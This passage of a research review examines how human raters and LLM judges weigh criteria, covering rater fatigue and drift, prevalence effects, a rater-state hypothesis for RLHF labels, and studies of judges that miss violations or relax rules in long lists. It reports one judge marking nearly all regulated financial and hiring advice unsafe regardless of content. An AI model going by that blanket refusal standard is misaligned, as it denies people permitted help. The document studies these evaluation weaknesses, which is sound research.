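The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. Each student's standards may have shifted between sessions, but the long gaps came mostly in the late batches, so the effect of the gap is hard to separate from the effect of weeks of work. Students labelling at the same time may also have talked to each other. Labelling speed explained little of the disagreement. The median time per label fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but the largest speed-up came while agreement was still high.

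Whatever caused the decline, a task with one label per item can't show neglect of a criterion. The students answered a single question about each tweet, and a wrong answer lowers agreement in the same way whether the student was tired, distracted or newly unsure where "neutral" ends. To detect neglect, a study needs at least two criteria, so that ratings on one can get worse while ratings on another don't. The closest evidence here is the confusion between negative and neutral, which accounted for 1,448 disagreements between pairs of annotators, compared with 420 for positive and neutral. Abdulmumin and colleagues say in one passage that this confusion grew in late batches and in another that it was stable. Even if it grew, that would show confusion between two points on one scale rather than neglect of a criterion.

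### Accuracy and severity in exam scoring

Exam boards can measure accuracy more directly by mixing responses with known correct scores into a rater's normal work. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters of the TOEFL speaking test, an English exam, under four work schedules. The raters scored about 14,000 recordings, of which 5,446 had scores set in advance. Accuracy was high overall, but raters with shorter shifts or shorter sessions were on average more accurate, consistent and productive. The best results came from a six-hour shift split into three two-hour sessions. This is good evidence that long sessions harm scoring in general, but it doesn't show which qualities of a spoken answer the tired raters misjudged.

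Many other studies measure severity, and they disagree even about whether tired raters become harsher or more lenient. In *The effect of raters fatigue on scoring EFL writing tasks* (Mahshanian and Shahnazari, 2020), four Iranian teachers of English each scored 28 essays in about three hours without a break. Their average score rose from 4.7 for the first four essays to 7.0 for the last four, on a scale from 0 to 9. Two teachers scored the essays in reverse order, so easier essays at the end of the pile cannot explain the rise. In interviews, three of the four said that fatigue had made them more lenient.

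Medical school examiners, by contrast, seem to become harsher as an exam goes on. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* found that examiners scored the same videoed performances 1.3 points, or 6.2 percent, lower late in a clinical exam than early in it, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, a review, cites a study by Hope and Cameron in which marks were 3.27 percent higher for the first students of the day than for the last.

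Drift can also make marking more accurate. *Changes in the severity of marking* (2009), a report for England's National Assessment Agency, examined quality checks on a national writing test for schoolchildren. Most changes in severity were not statistically significant. On the shorter writing task, experienced markers became a quarter of a mark more lenient by the fifth check, and new markers half a mark. Both groups had started out too harsh, so this brought them closer to the correct marks. The markers knew they were being watched and could lose the job, so their ordinary marking may have drifted more.

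Averages like these can also hide changes in individual raters. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) covers a national writing exam from 2002 to 2014 and finds that individual raters' severity and consistency both varied from year to year. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, studied the scoring of a 2002 American literature exam. Some raters became more or less accurate as scoring went on, while others changed how they used the scale's categories.

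The second kind of change could turn into neglect. Suppose a rater who used to give scores from 1 to 5 starts giving only 2 to 4, so that every score moves halfway towards 3. The responses stay in the same order, but a given difference in quality now changes the score by half as much. If this happened only to the honesty scores in a rubric that scores each criterion separately, honesty would lose half its weight in the total, and the rater's average honesty score might not change. The literature exam can't show whether this happens, because its raters gave each essay one overall score.

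### Drift on separate criteria

A few studies tracked each criterion separately. Corey Palermo, Michael Bunch and Kirk Ridge analysed three years of scoring in a test used by several American states, and their employer summarised the results in *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (Measurement Incorporated, 2019). Essay raters became slightly harsher on some traits of writing and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect on students was less than one point on scales that span 432 to 582 points. Opposite drifts partly cancel in a total, which is one reason to look at each trait. However, the study measured only severity. If raters take the same amount off everyone's score for organisation, a well-organised essay keeps its full advantage over a badly organised one.

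Correlations with expert scores come closer to measuring weight, because they fall when a rater responds less to real differences. *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* reports such correlations for 315 practitioners trained to rate children's functioning on an eight-part clinical scale. They rated test cases at the start and after one year, and 193 did so again after three years.

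| Part of the scale | Start | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.953 | 0.885 | 0.945 |
| Mood and emotions | 0.911 | 0.953 | 0.916 |
| Total score | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.986 |

The total hardly moved while accuracy on behaviour dipped and recovered, so anyone who monitored only the total would have missed the dip. The dip was probably concentrated in a minority of raters, since the standard deviation of the correlations for behaviour rose from 0.06 to 0.17 in the first year. Added random error can lower a correlation, as can a lower weight, so this is evidence of lost accuracy on one criterion but only indirect evidence of neglect.

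The most suggestive study of fatigue is Mahshanian, Eslami Rasekh and Ketabi's *Raters' Fatigue and Their Comments During Scoring Writing Essays* (2017), which counted six types of comment that raters wrote in the margins. It used the same raters, and apparently the same essays, as the 2020 study, so the two are not independent. From the first four essays to the last four, comments on organisation fell by 72 percent and those on word choice by 65 percent, while comments on grammar fell by only 19 percent. Grammar's share of all comments rose from 59 to 72 percent.

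Two raters read the essays in the opposite order from the other two, so groups at equal distances from the beginning and the end contain the same essays, which allows a stricter comparison. This assumes that the groups follow each rater's working order, as the description implies.

| Comments per essay | Essays read 1st–4th and 25th–28th | Essays read 5th–8th and 21st–24th | Essays read 9th–12th and 17th–20th |
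|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 12.63 → 10.19 | 13.50 → 9.50 | 10.69 → 11.38 |
| Word choice | 1.94 → 0.69 | 1.31 → 1.06 | 1.50 → 0.88 |
| Organisation | 2.25 → 0.63 | 0.75 → 1.44 | 1.50 → 0.88 |

Comments on word choice fell by an average of 45 percent across the three comparisons, those on organisation by 35 percent and those on grammar by 16 percent. Only comments on word choice fell in every comparison, and comments on organisation nearly doubled in the middle one. With four raters, a pattern this uneven could be due to chance. The published figures for spelling and capitalisation are identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.

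Even a reliable drop in comments would not prove that organisation counted for less, because a tired rater may notice a muddled essay and mark it down without writing a note. The raters gave a single overall score, and neither paper relates that score to the faults in each essay. Mahshanian and Shahnazari did find that essays with fewer comments tended to have higher scores, with a correlation of −0.69. That would happen if tired raters either missed more faults or saw them and decided not to penalise them.

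### When violations become rare

Raters may also start to miss violations because they seldom see any. Violations normally become rarer as training makes a model safer. Two well-known psychology experiments predict opposite errors in this situation.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7 percent of the tools. When only 1 percent of the images did, people stopped looking sooner and missed 30 percent.

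Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed people a long series of dots and asked whether each was blue or purple. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. They did so even when the researchers warned them or paid them to be consistent. In another experiment, people judging whether research proposals were unethical rejected more of the ambiguous ones as clearly unethical ones became rarer.

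In the luggage task, people search for a target that may be hidden and choose when to give up. A rater looking for one invented statistic in a long answer does much the same, and will probably miss more errors when errors are rare. In the dot task, everything is in plain view, and the difficulty is deciding where to set the cutoff. Judging whether a joke is offensive or a piece of advice is too risky is more like the dot task, so raters of a very safe model may begin to flag responses that they would once have passed.

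In *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that people who learned after each trial whether they were right became more reluctant to report a rare target, while people without feedback became more willing to. Raters who seldom hear whether a label was correct should therefore tend to apply it more broadly, at least for violations that are easy to see.

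Both misses and false alarms reduce the effective weight of a pass-or-fail criterion. If misses rise from 7 to 30 percent and there are no false alarms, the gap between the pass rates for harmless and harmful responses falls from 0.93 to 0.70. If raters catch every violation but wrongly fail 10 percent of harmless responses, the gap is 0.90. In training, misses leave harmful answers unpenalized, while false alarms teach a model to avoid harmless subjects. None of these experiments used AI responses, so the effects may differ in size for them.

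### The rater-state hypothesis

Conditions other than fatigue could also change a rater's preferences. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that preferences also depend on the rater's state, meaning their current mood, attention and ability to regulate emotions. Many people who label data for AI companies read about violence, abuse or self-harm for long periods. If this changes which responses they prefer, the data reflect an average of their preferences across different states rather than one stable preference.

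In the simplest version of their model, a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in an altered state, which changes the probability of preferring response A by δ. The average probability is then

p̄ = p₀ + fδ

where p₀ is the probability without the altered state. If a fifth of the labels are affected and the change is 15 percentage points, the average moves by 3 points, for example from 50 to 53 percent.

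Collecting more labels cancels out the effects of raters' states only if those effects average zero. If they push judgments mostly one way, the 3-point shift remains however many labels a company collects, even if the raters never meet and their states are statistically independent.

Shared working conditions may push the raters' states in one direction, and they also correlate the raters' judgments. For N raters in groups of n, with a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective number of independent raters is N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to only about 48 independent raters. With one label from each of 1,000 independent raters, a 3-point shift is nearly twice the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation. With 48, it is less than half the standard error. The correlation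 therefore makes a shift of the same size much harder to detect.

The hypothesis also predicts that distressed raters will prefer responses that offer comfort immediately, validate the user unconditionally, and delay practical suggestions. When applying a rubric, these raters would give more weight to warmth and less to guidance. The most direct of the five predictions is that this preference grows with a rater's cumulative exposure to distressing content. Only companies with records of individual raters can test this, and they would have to separate the effect of exposure from the effects of practice and changes in the tasks.

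The other four predictions concern trained models. For example, the comforting style should be strongest in replies about trauma or loneliness and weakest in replies to neutral questions. Models trained with different groups of raters should also differ most on emotional prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that such patterns could have other causes, since a company may simply have trained its model to be warm. The hypothesis would lose support if labels stayed stable over time after allowing for changes in topic, model version and rubric.

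No data yet confirm any of this. The numbers in the model are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation between raters' states in preference labelling. Evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers review harmful posts, and conditions may differ in preference labelling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study on three versions of an open model, but it would test only whether their measures of emotional style are reliable.

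### The missing experiment

None of these studies tracked people over time as they chose between AI responses with planted violations of each criterion. Such an experiment would pair a sound response with a copy containing a single fault, such as a false claim, an unsafe instruction or a broken formatting rule, and scatter these pairs through the raters' ordinary work. Some raters would see a given pair early and others late, so that researchers would not mistake differences between pairs for changes in the raters.

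Raters who begin to neglect one criterion should get worse at spotting faults on that criterion but not on the others. Suppose they compare pairs in which one response is sound and the other contains either a false claim or a formatting error, and at first they choose the sound response 80 percent of the time for both kinds of fault. If after several hours the figure falls to 70 percent for false claims but stays at 80 for formatting errors, factual accuracy has lost influence on their choices. If both figures fall to 70, the raters are just working less carefully. General leniency can't produce either result, because it applies equally to both responses in a pair.

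To tell whether raters missed the fault or saw it and gave it little weight, the experimenter could ask them at the end whether they had noticed it in the last few pairs. Asking earlier would remind them of the criterion and could change their later choices.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a 10-point drop on false claims and no drop on formatting, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the experiment would need about 540 judgments per criterion in each period, and more if judgments by the same rater are correlated. If only one pair in a hundred contains a planted false claim, the experiment would need about 54,000 labels in each period. Planting faults more often would reduce the number of labels needed, but raters may catch common faults that they would miss if the faults were rare. The experimenter should therefore use at least two rates of planted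 faults. Some raters should also be randomly assigned to shorter sessions with the same total number of pairs, which would help separate fatigue from practice.

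## How do LLM judges weigh the criteria they are given?

Developers often list criteria in an LLM judge's prompt without specifying how much each one should count, so the weighting depends on the judge's own tendencies. Early evidence suggested that judges give style far more weight than accuracy or safety. Larger studies from 2026 found that the weights differ widely between judges, and that judges often disagree on more basic questions, such as which of two responses is more accurate.

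### Style and correctness in the overall verdict

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, gave LLM judges five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which a judge compares each model's answer with that of a fixed baseline, an early version of GPT-4. For each question, the judge first picked the better answer on each criterion and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers did not tell the judge how to weigh the criteria, but they instructed it to assess each one separately and not to favour longer answers.

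Each model therefore had an overall score and five criterion scores. Feuer and colleagues used four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic to calculate how closely each criterion score tracked the overall score across models.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score (mean of four judges) | Standard deviation between judges |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 | 0.00 |
| Completeness | 0.963 | 0.04 |
| Correctness | 0.881 | 0.08 |
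| Safety | 0.727 | 0.15 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 | 0.13 |

The researchers expected a judge that wasn't told which criteria to prioritize to treat them equally, but concluded that judges nearly ignore some criteria and emphasize others. They think this explains why one small fine-tuned model, which answered every question at length and with bland politeness, scored higher than a version of GPT-4.

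But correlations across models are weak evidence of how a judge weighs criteria. If the more accurate models also write better, which is an example of true halo, a judge that decided every comparison on correctness alone would still produce a high correlation for style. Feuer and colleagues checked for this overlap with a factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain many scores. In 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o, correctness, completeness and style all depended about equally on one such quantity, with loadings of 0.81 to 0.84 out of a maximum of 1. The order of the criteria in the prompt may also have mattered, because style came last and a judge that followed the list wrote its style verdict just before its overall verdict.

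The low figure for conciseness is also ambiguous. Short answers tend to be less complete, so a judge could reward brevity and still give short answers lower total scores.

The safety figure is the least informative of the five because most models had nearly identical safety scores, so the correlation depends on the few that differed. A low correlation, like a small variance share, can mean only that a criterion hardly varies. In the earlier example of three equally weighted, uncorrelated criteria, harmlessness would correlate with the total at only 0.09. The safety figure of 0.727 is therefore weak evidence of how a judge would treat a plainly unsafe answer.

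Feuer and colleagues' second experiment comes closer to measuring marginal weights. They altered one model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. A sarcastic tone cut the model's score by 96 percent, and compressing the answers cut it by 63 percent. Changing one important fact in each answer cut it by only 13 percent, and repetitive wording by 8 percent.

These changes differ greatly in size. The published sarcastic example mocks the reader in almost every line, while the published factual error reverses one piece of advice about formatting data, deep in a long answer about building a chatbot. Compression also removed tips and explanations, which made the answers less complete. The rubric asked for a friendly tone, so the judge was right to penalize sarcasm, but the experiment can't show how large that penalty should have been relative to the penalty for a single error. The 13 percent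 loss could mean that the judge missed many of the errors or that it noticed them and deducted little.

### Perception and prioritization

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these two explanations by asking judges about individual qualities and the overall winner in different calls. Their dataset has 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public sources, including LMArena and HH-RLHF. They ran 21 open-weight judges, from very small models to Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters). Each judge compared the responses in each pair on 87 attributes, such as factual accuracy, warmth, verbosity and harmfulness. The judges assessed each attribute in a separate call and repeated it with the order of the responses swapped, so the attribute comparisons took about 183 million calls.

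Cao and colleagues call the attribute comparisons perception, and the influence of each attribute on the overall choice prioritization. They estimated the second from the first with a logistic model for each judge:

P(judge prefers A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here dᵢ is 1 if the judge finds more of attribute i in response A, −1 if it finds more in B, and 0 if it gives no clear answer or changes its answer when the order of the responses is swapped. The weight wᵢ is the attribute's influence, b is a constant, and σ again converts the sum into a probability. For example, the judge Gemma 4 31B has a weight of 0.52 for following instructions, one of its largest. Since σ(0.52) is 0.63, this judge has a 63 percent chance of preferring the response that follows instructions better if everything else is balanced.

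Cao and colleagues point out that the fitted weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation. The formula assumes that attributes add up, whereas a judge might give weight to warmth in a message about grief and ignore it in a question about tax. Still, the formula predicted about 82 percent of the judges' verdicts on pairs it had not been fitted to. The judges also didn't have the list of attributes when they gave their overall verdicts, so the weights show their default priorities and not how well they follow a rubric. A related idea, schematic adherence, concerns how much of a judge's verdict is explained by its own scores on the rubric's criteria.

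### Where judges agree

Cao and colleagues found that LLM judges largely agreed on how two responses differed even when they disagreed about which was better. They excluded two small judges that chose whichever response came second about 80 percent of the time. When two of the remaining 19 judges chose the same winner, they agreed on 91.9 percent of attribute comparisons, compared with 85.9 percent when they chose different winners. In one example, 8 judges preferred the first of two home-workout plans and 11 preferred the second. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the first more insightful.

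Seven people showed a similar pattern on 21 response pairs that the models had disagreed about. They agreed on the better response 57.6 percent of the time and on individual attributes 92.8 percent of the time. But the researchers picked these pairs by hand and asked about only two or three attributes for each, so the figures don't show how common the pattern is among human raters.

The 85.9 percent figure also needs qualification, because it counts an attribute only if both judges gave a definite answer that did not change after the swap, which happened in about 22 percent of cases. With a single reading of each attribute, agreement between judges who chose different winners drops to 69.5 percent. On matched pairs of responses, judges agree about as often on single readings of attributes (76.5 percent) as on the overall winner (76.7 percent). If "no clear difference" counts as an answer,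 judges agree less on attributes than on winners, after correction for chance. Judges therefore often agree on an attribute when both hold a firm view of it, but they often disagree about whether the responses differ on it at all.

Agreement also varies a great deal between attributes. These figures cover all 21 judges, for pairs of judges that chose different winners:

| Attribute | Agreement on which response has more | Both judges gave a stable answer |
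|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 91.5% | 5.0% |
| Hallucination rate | 89.2% | 13.6% |
| Strategy quality | 68.4% | 21.6% |
| Final-answer correctness | 66.0% | 9.9% |
| Factual accuracy | 64.2% | 14.8% |

If one response is more factually accurate than the other and two judges disagree about which one it is, exactly one judge is wrong. The judges disagreed in 35.8 percent of these comparisons, so on average they were wrong at least 17.9 percent of the time. The true rate is higher if they sometimes make the same mistake. These figures cover only the cases in which both judges answered consistently.

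When two judges choose the same winner, their agreement on factual accuracy rises to 86.9 percent. Judges may have chosen different winners because they read the facts differently. There could also be a halo effect, in which a judge's general impression of a text influences its verdict on accuracy. Separate calls prevent a judge from copying its earlier verdict, but the same model may form the same impression each time it reads the text.

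### How much each attribute counts

Differences in perception can't explain every split verdict. Cao and colleagues examined cases in which two judges gave stable answers on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners 14.5 percent of the time, compared with 21.8 percent when they disagreed on at least one attribute. Some of the splits despite full agreement are probably due to qualities on which at least one judge had no stable answer. Raising the minimum to 40 shared attributes lowers the rate of these splits to 7.5 percent, although the stricter rule also selects different response pairs.

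Each judge's fitted weights are stable, but they differ from those of other judges. When Cao and colleagues estimated each judge's weights separately on two halves of the data, the reliability was between 0.911 and 0.986, where 1 means identical results. The average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.609. Estimation error explains little of this disagreement, because the correlation was 0.944 in simulations where every judge had the same true weights. The disagreement also remained, with a correlation of 0.575, when the researchers replaced each judge's own attribute comparisons with the majority view of all 19 judges. The formula then predicted verdicts almost as well as before.

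These results complicate the idea that judges put style first. On average, harmfulness had the largest weight of the 87 attributes, more than five times that of a typical attribute, followed by final-answer correctness at about four times. Verbosity and formatting had less influence than a typical attribute. But the weights differed greatly between judges, so a developer can't infer one judge's priorities from another's. With the majority's attribute comparisons as inputs, Mistral Small gave its largest positive weight to formatting, and Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to a correct final answer. The study included none of Feuer and colleagues' four judges, so it doesn't overturn their result for those models.

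Harmfulness has a large marginal weight but probably a small variance share, because a typical judge found a stable difference in harmfulness in only about 13 percent of pairs. The weight also varied between judges about five times as much as estimation error would produce. Two judges can therefore agree on almost all ordinary responses but treat a rare harmful one quite differently.

The average weight for factual accuracy was much smaller, only slightly above that of a typical attribute. This may understate how much accuracy matters, because the list also includes final-answer correctness, hallucination rate, logical validity and other closely related attributes, and a fit like this splits the weight among attributes that overlap. Adding up their weights wouldn't give a reliable total either, since the attributes rarely change one at a time.

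### Reweighting and rubric prompts

If a judge compares attributes correctly but gives them the wrong weights, changing only the weights should improve its verdicts. Cao and colleagues kept the judges and their attribute comparisons the same and fitted new weights for each of the 17 sources. They used three quarters of the labelled pairs for fitting and the rest for testing. Average agreement with the sources' labels rose from 66.48 to 71.97 percent, and all 21 judges improved. Part of the gain comes from one benchmark, RM-Bench, where style differences in the selected pairs were nearly enough to identify the right answer. Without it, the average gain was 3.99 percentage points.

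Some of the improvement may also come from taking more measurements. The original verdict used one call, while the reweighted verdict used 87 comparisons in two orders, which averages out some of the judge's random errors.

Reweighting a judge to agree better with a set of labels improves it only if the people or programs that supplied the labels gave each criterion the right weight. If they neglected a criterion, reweighting cannot restore its weight. Datasets differ in what their labels favor. Choosing the more verbose response matches 79 percent of the labels in Nectar, an AI-labelled dataset, but only 27 percent in PPE Best-of-K, a benchmark. Reweighting a judge to match LMArena votes would presumably teach it the voters' dislike of refusals, including appropriate ones.

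Many developers would try the simpler solution of writing the important criteria into the judge's prompt. Cao and colleagues tested this on four judges. For each judge and source, they took the six attributes with the largest weights in the fit to the labels, then either listed them in a rubric prompt or used fitted weights to combine the judge's existing comparisons on them.

| Judge | Gain in agreement from rubric prompt (points) | Gain from reweighting the same six attributes (points) | Similarity to target weights before and after the rubric prompt |
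|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.03 | 4.79 | 59% → 54% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.40 | 4.20 | 60% → 74% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.53 | 2.46 | 51% → 72% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.16 | 3.78 | 70% → 72% |

With the rubric prompts, all four judges agreed with the labels more often. Three also moved closer to the target weights, but Qwen3.5-4B moved further away. For all four judges, the original attribute comparisons predicted the new verdicts less well than the old ones, so the prompt had changed something besides the weights, perhaps how the judge read the responses or combined what it found. A rubric prompt can therefore shift a judge's priorities, but a developer can't use it to set a particular weight or infer the weights from higher agreement. These rubrics named the criteria but left their relative importance to the judge, so the experiment doesn't show how well judges would follow explicit numerical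 weights.

### Disagreement about what counts as safe

Judges agree closely on which of two responses is more harmful, but much less on whether a single response is safe, at least outside the obvious cases. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges answer six yes-or-no questions about GPT-4o-mini's responses to 356 requests. The questions covered safety, helpfulness, refusal, explanation, warnings and cultural sensitivity. Of the requests, 300 asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The other 56 involved violence, crime, self-harm and similar subjects.

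The results below are for English. Krippendorff's α measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Criterion | Regulated advice and decisions: α (raw agreement) | Violence and similar: α (raw agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| Helpfulness | 0.19 (90%) | 0.78 (90%) |
| Refusal | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95%) |
| Warnings | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |
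| Explanation | 0.54 (77%) | 0.52 (77%) |
| Cultural sensitivity | 0.19 (85%) | 0.03 (54%) |

Judges agreed on the safety of regulated advice 74 percent of the time, but their agreement as measured by α was no better than chance. In a simplified example of how this can happen, five judges mark every response as safe and a sixth marks three quarters of them as unsafe. Two judges picked at random then agree 75 percent of the time. But 87.5 percent of the labels are "safe", so two labels drawn at random would match 78 percent of the time. α is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, which here is 1 − 0.25 / 0.22, or about −0.14.

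The real judges behaved somewhat like this. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the regulated advice as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. GPT-4o-mini, which had written the responses, gave them all the same safety label, in English and in translations into five other languages, so safety would not affect any comparison based on its scores.

Both judges may have noticed everything in the advice but applied different ideas of safety, since the one-line question didn't specify which idea to use. The researchers had no correct labels to compare the judges with, so the study can't show which idea is better. Adding more judges doesn't solve this problem. If five lenient judges outvote a strict one, the panel adopts the lenient standard even though nobody chose it.

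Vishnubhotla and colleagues also read some of the explanations that one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave for its answers in English and Hindi. GPT-4o-mini often made predictions about things like a person's credit score without hedging or adding a disclaimer, and the judge did not point out that a warning was missing. In general, the judge was better at recognizing appropriate content than at noticing omissions. The prompt had only six criteria, so these failures were not caused by a long list of rules, which can create problems of its own. In one case, the judge marked a response as safe in English but its Hindi translation as unsafe because it lacked a warning.

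In several other cases, the judge described a safety problem in its comments on helpfulness or warnings but still marked the response as safe. The safety labels alone therefore don't show whether the judge missed a problem or noticed it and didn't count it under safety.

### Information that doesn't reach the score

A judge's internal state may also contain information that is missing from its output. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looked for such information in two judges of about 27 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. The judges rated 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, with a separate call for each criterion. Three experts and five crowdworkers had already rated the same summaries.

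The researchers recorded each judge's activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of the network, just before it produced a score. They used a sparse autoencoder to break these into features and kept the few dozen that were active more often for summaries that experts rated high, or for those they rated low. They trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the experts' rating from those features, using 1,280 summaries for training and the other 320 for testing. The table shows agreement with the median expert rating, again measured by α.

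| Criterion | Gemma 3: reported score | Gemma 3: probe | Qwen 3.5: reported score | Qwen 3.5: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probes did better in seven of the eight cases, though the differences for relevance are small enough to be due to chance. The comparison favours the probes because they learned from expert ratings and the judges did not. Haldar and colleagues therefore also trained a model to correct the judges' output scores. This helped, but the corrected scores still agreed with the experts less than the probes did.

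Fluency has the largest gap, much of it because the judges usually gave less than a 5, the score experts gave 86 percent of the summaries. The judges still tended to rank the more fluent summaries higher, with modest rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.30. Their lower scores may even have been correct under the rubric, which penalized capitalization errors, since all the summaries were in lower case. A uniform penalty like this cancels out when a developer compares two summaries, but it matters if a summary has to reach a minimum score.

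A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the judge uses it to pick a score. To find out, researchers would have to change the relevant features and see whether the score changes.

The study also compared how well different groups of raters kept the criteria separate. For each group, Haldar and colleagues calculated the agreement between its scores on every pair of criteria and averaged the results. The average was 0.45 for crowdworkers, 0.05 for experts, 0.10 for Gemma 3 and 0.06 for Qwen 3.5. The crowdworkers' four scores were close to one general impression repeated four times, as a strong halo effect would produce. Their ratings had little relation to the experts' ratings on coherence and relevance, and agreement was negative on consistency and fluency.

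The judges separated the criteria about as much as the experts did, but the relationships between their scores differed. Experts' scores for consistency and fluency were positively correlated (0.43), while Gemma 3's were negatively correlated (−0.42). A judge that separates the criteria therefore may not be applying each one correctly.

Feuer and colleagues' judges had much more trouble keeping correctness, completeness and style apart than Haldar and colleagues' judges did. Feuer's judges gave all their verdicts in one reply, while Haldar's graded each criterion in a new call. Grading the criteria separately may have reduced the halo effect, but the judges and tasks also differed, so confirming this would require an experiment that varies only the number of calls.

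### Missed violations and low weights

The clearest failures of detection are the missing warnings and the errors about which response is more accurate, and giving those criteria more weight would not fix them. The clearest evidence on weighting comes from judges that agree on a long list of attributes but still choose different winners. Their priorities differ, but whether a judge is neglecting a criterion depends on what the rubric's designers wanted. Gemini 2.5 Flash described safety problems and then left them out of its safety label, which is closer to a problem of weighting than of detection because reading the text better would not have fixed it.

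Cao and colleagues also tried to compare the effects of perception and weights by replacing one part at a time of the formula that predicts a judge's verdicts. The formula's accuracy fell from 82.2 to 73.9 percent with attribute comparisons from another source, but only to 79.9 percent with the weights of a different judge, Qwen3.5-27B. The two replacements are not equally large changes, so the result can't show that perception matters more in general. But it is a reason not to attribute every odd verdict to the judge's weights.

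A developer can often find out why a particular judge neglects a criterion by asking it about the suspected violation in a separate call. If the judge misses a false claim even when asked only about accuracy, the problem is detection. If it finds the claim in the separate call but barely lowers the overall score under the full rubric, it either gives the claim too little weight or overlooks it when there are other criteria to consider.

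## What happens to a single rule when a judge checks many at once?

A judge can catch a violation when it checks one rule, then pass the same response when that rule is part of a long list. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with a list of 57 rules. The judges in the study were usually more lenient about a rule when they checked it alongside the others. It is harder to tell whether that leniency is a mistake, because context can legitimately change what a rule requires, and a judge that checks one rule at a time can also be wrong.

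### A rule alone and a rule in a list

In one test case, an exhausted parent asks whether melatonin, a sleep aid, is safe for a 10-year-old, and wants a plain yes or no instead of advice to see a doctor. The AI replies that melatonin is generally considered safe for short-term use, gives a dose, and adds that in the parent's place it would probably try melatonin for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged this reply against the rule "Provide information without giving regulated advice". It found a violation when it checked that rule alone, because the reply recommended a specific dose of medication for a child, but it found no violations when it checked the rule together with 56 others.

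The 57 rules come from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Liao and colleagues shortened each rule to a line, such as "Be warm" or "Do not lie". They gave six judges 500 scenarios drawn from real conversations and from collections of unusual or difficult cases. Most scenarios consisted of a user's request and an AI's response. The judges were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and four open models. Because a judge's answer can vary between runs, they repeated every call five times and averaged the results.

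A judge could answer yes (the response violated the rules, scored 1), no (it didn't, scored 0), or unsure (scored ½). The researchers collected three kinds of judgment on each scenario. The full-ruleset judgment is the judge's overall verdict after reading all 57 rules. The same-call rule judgments are its verdicts on the individual rules, which it writes in the same reply just before the overall verdict. The separate-call rule judgments are its verdicts when it sees one rule per call, plus any other rules which that rule mentions.

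If breaking any rule breaks the ruleset, the overall verdict should equal the highest of the individual ones. A judge is therefore inconsistent on scenario s when

Y(s) ≠ max(Y₁(s), Y₂(s), …, Y₅₇(s))

Here Y(s) is the full-ruleset judgment and Yᵢ(s) is the judgment on rule i. In the melatonin case, checking the advice rule separately gives a 1, so the right-hand side is 1, but the full-ruleset judgment is 0.

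### Which rules the judges relaxed

Depending on the judge, 37 to 45 of the 57 rules (64.9 to 78.9 percent) had a significantly different violation rate when checked in the full list than when checked alone. In almost all of these cases, the judge was more lenient with the full list. Many of the largest shifts were on style rules, such as "Be concise and conversational", "Be creative" and "Be warm", where a missed violation does little harm.

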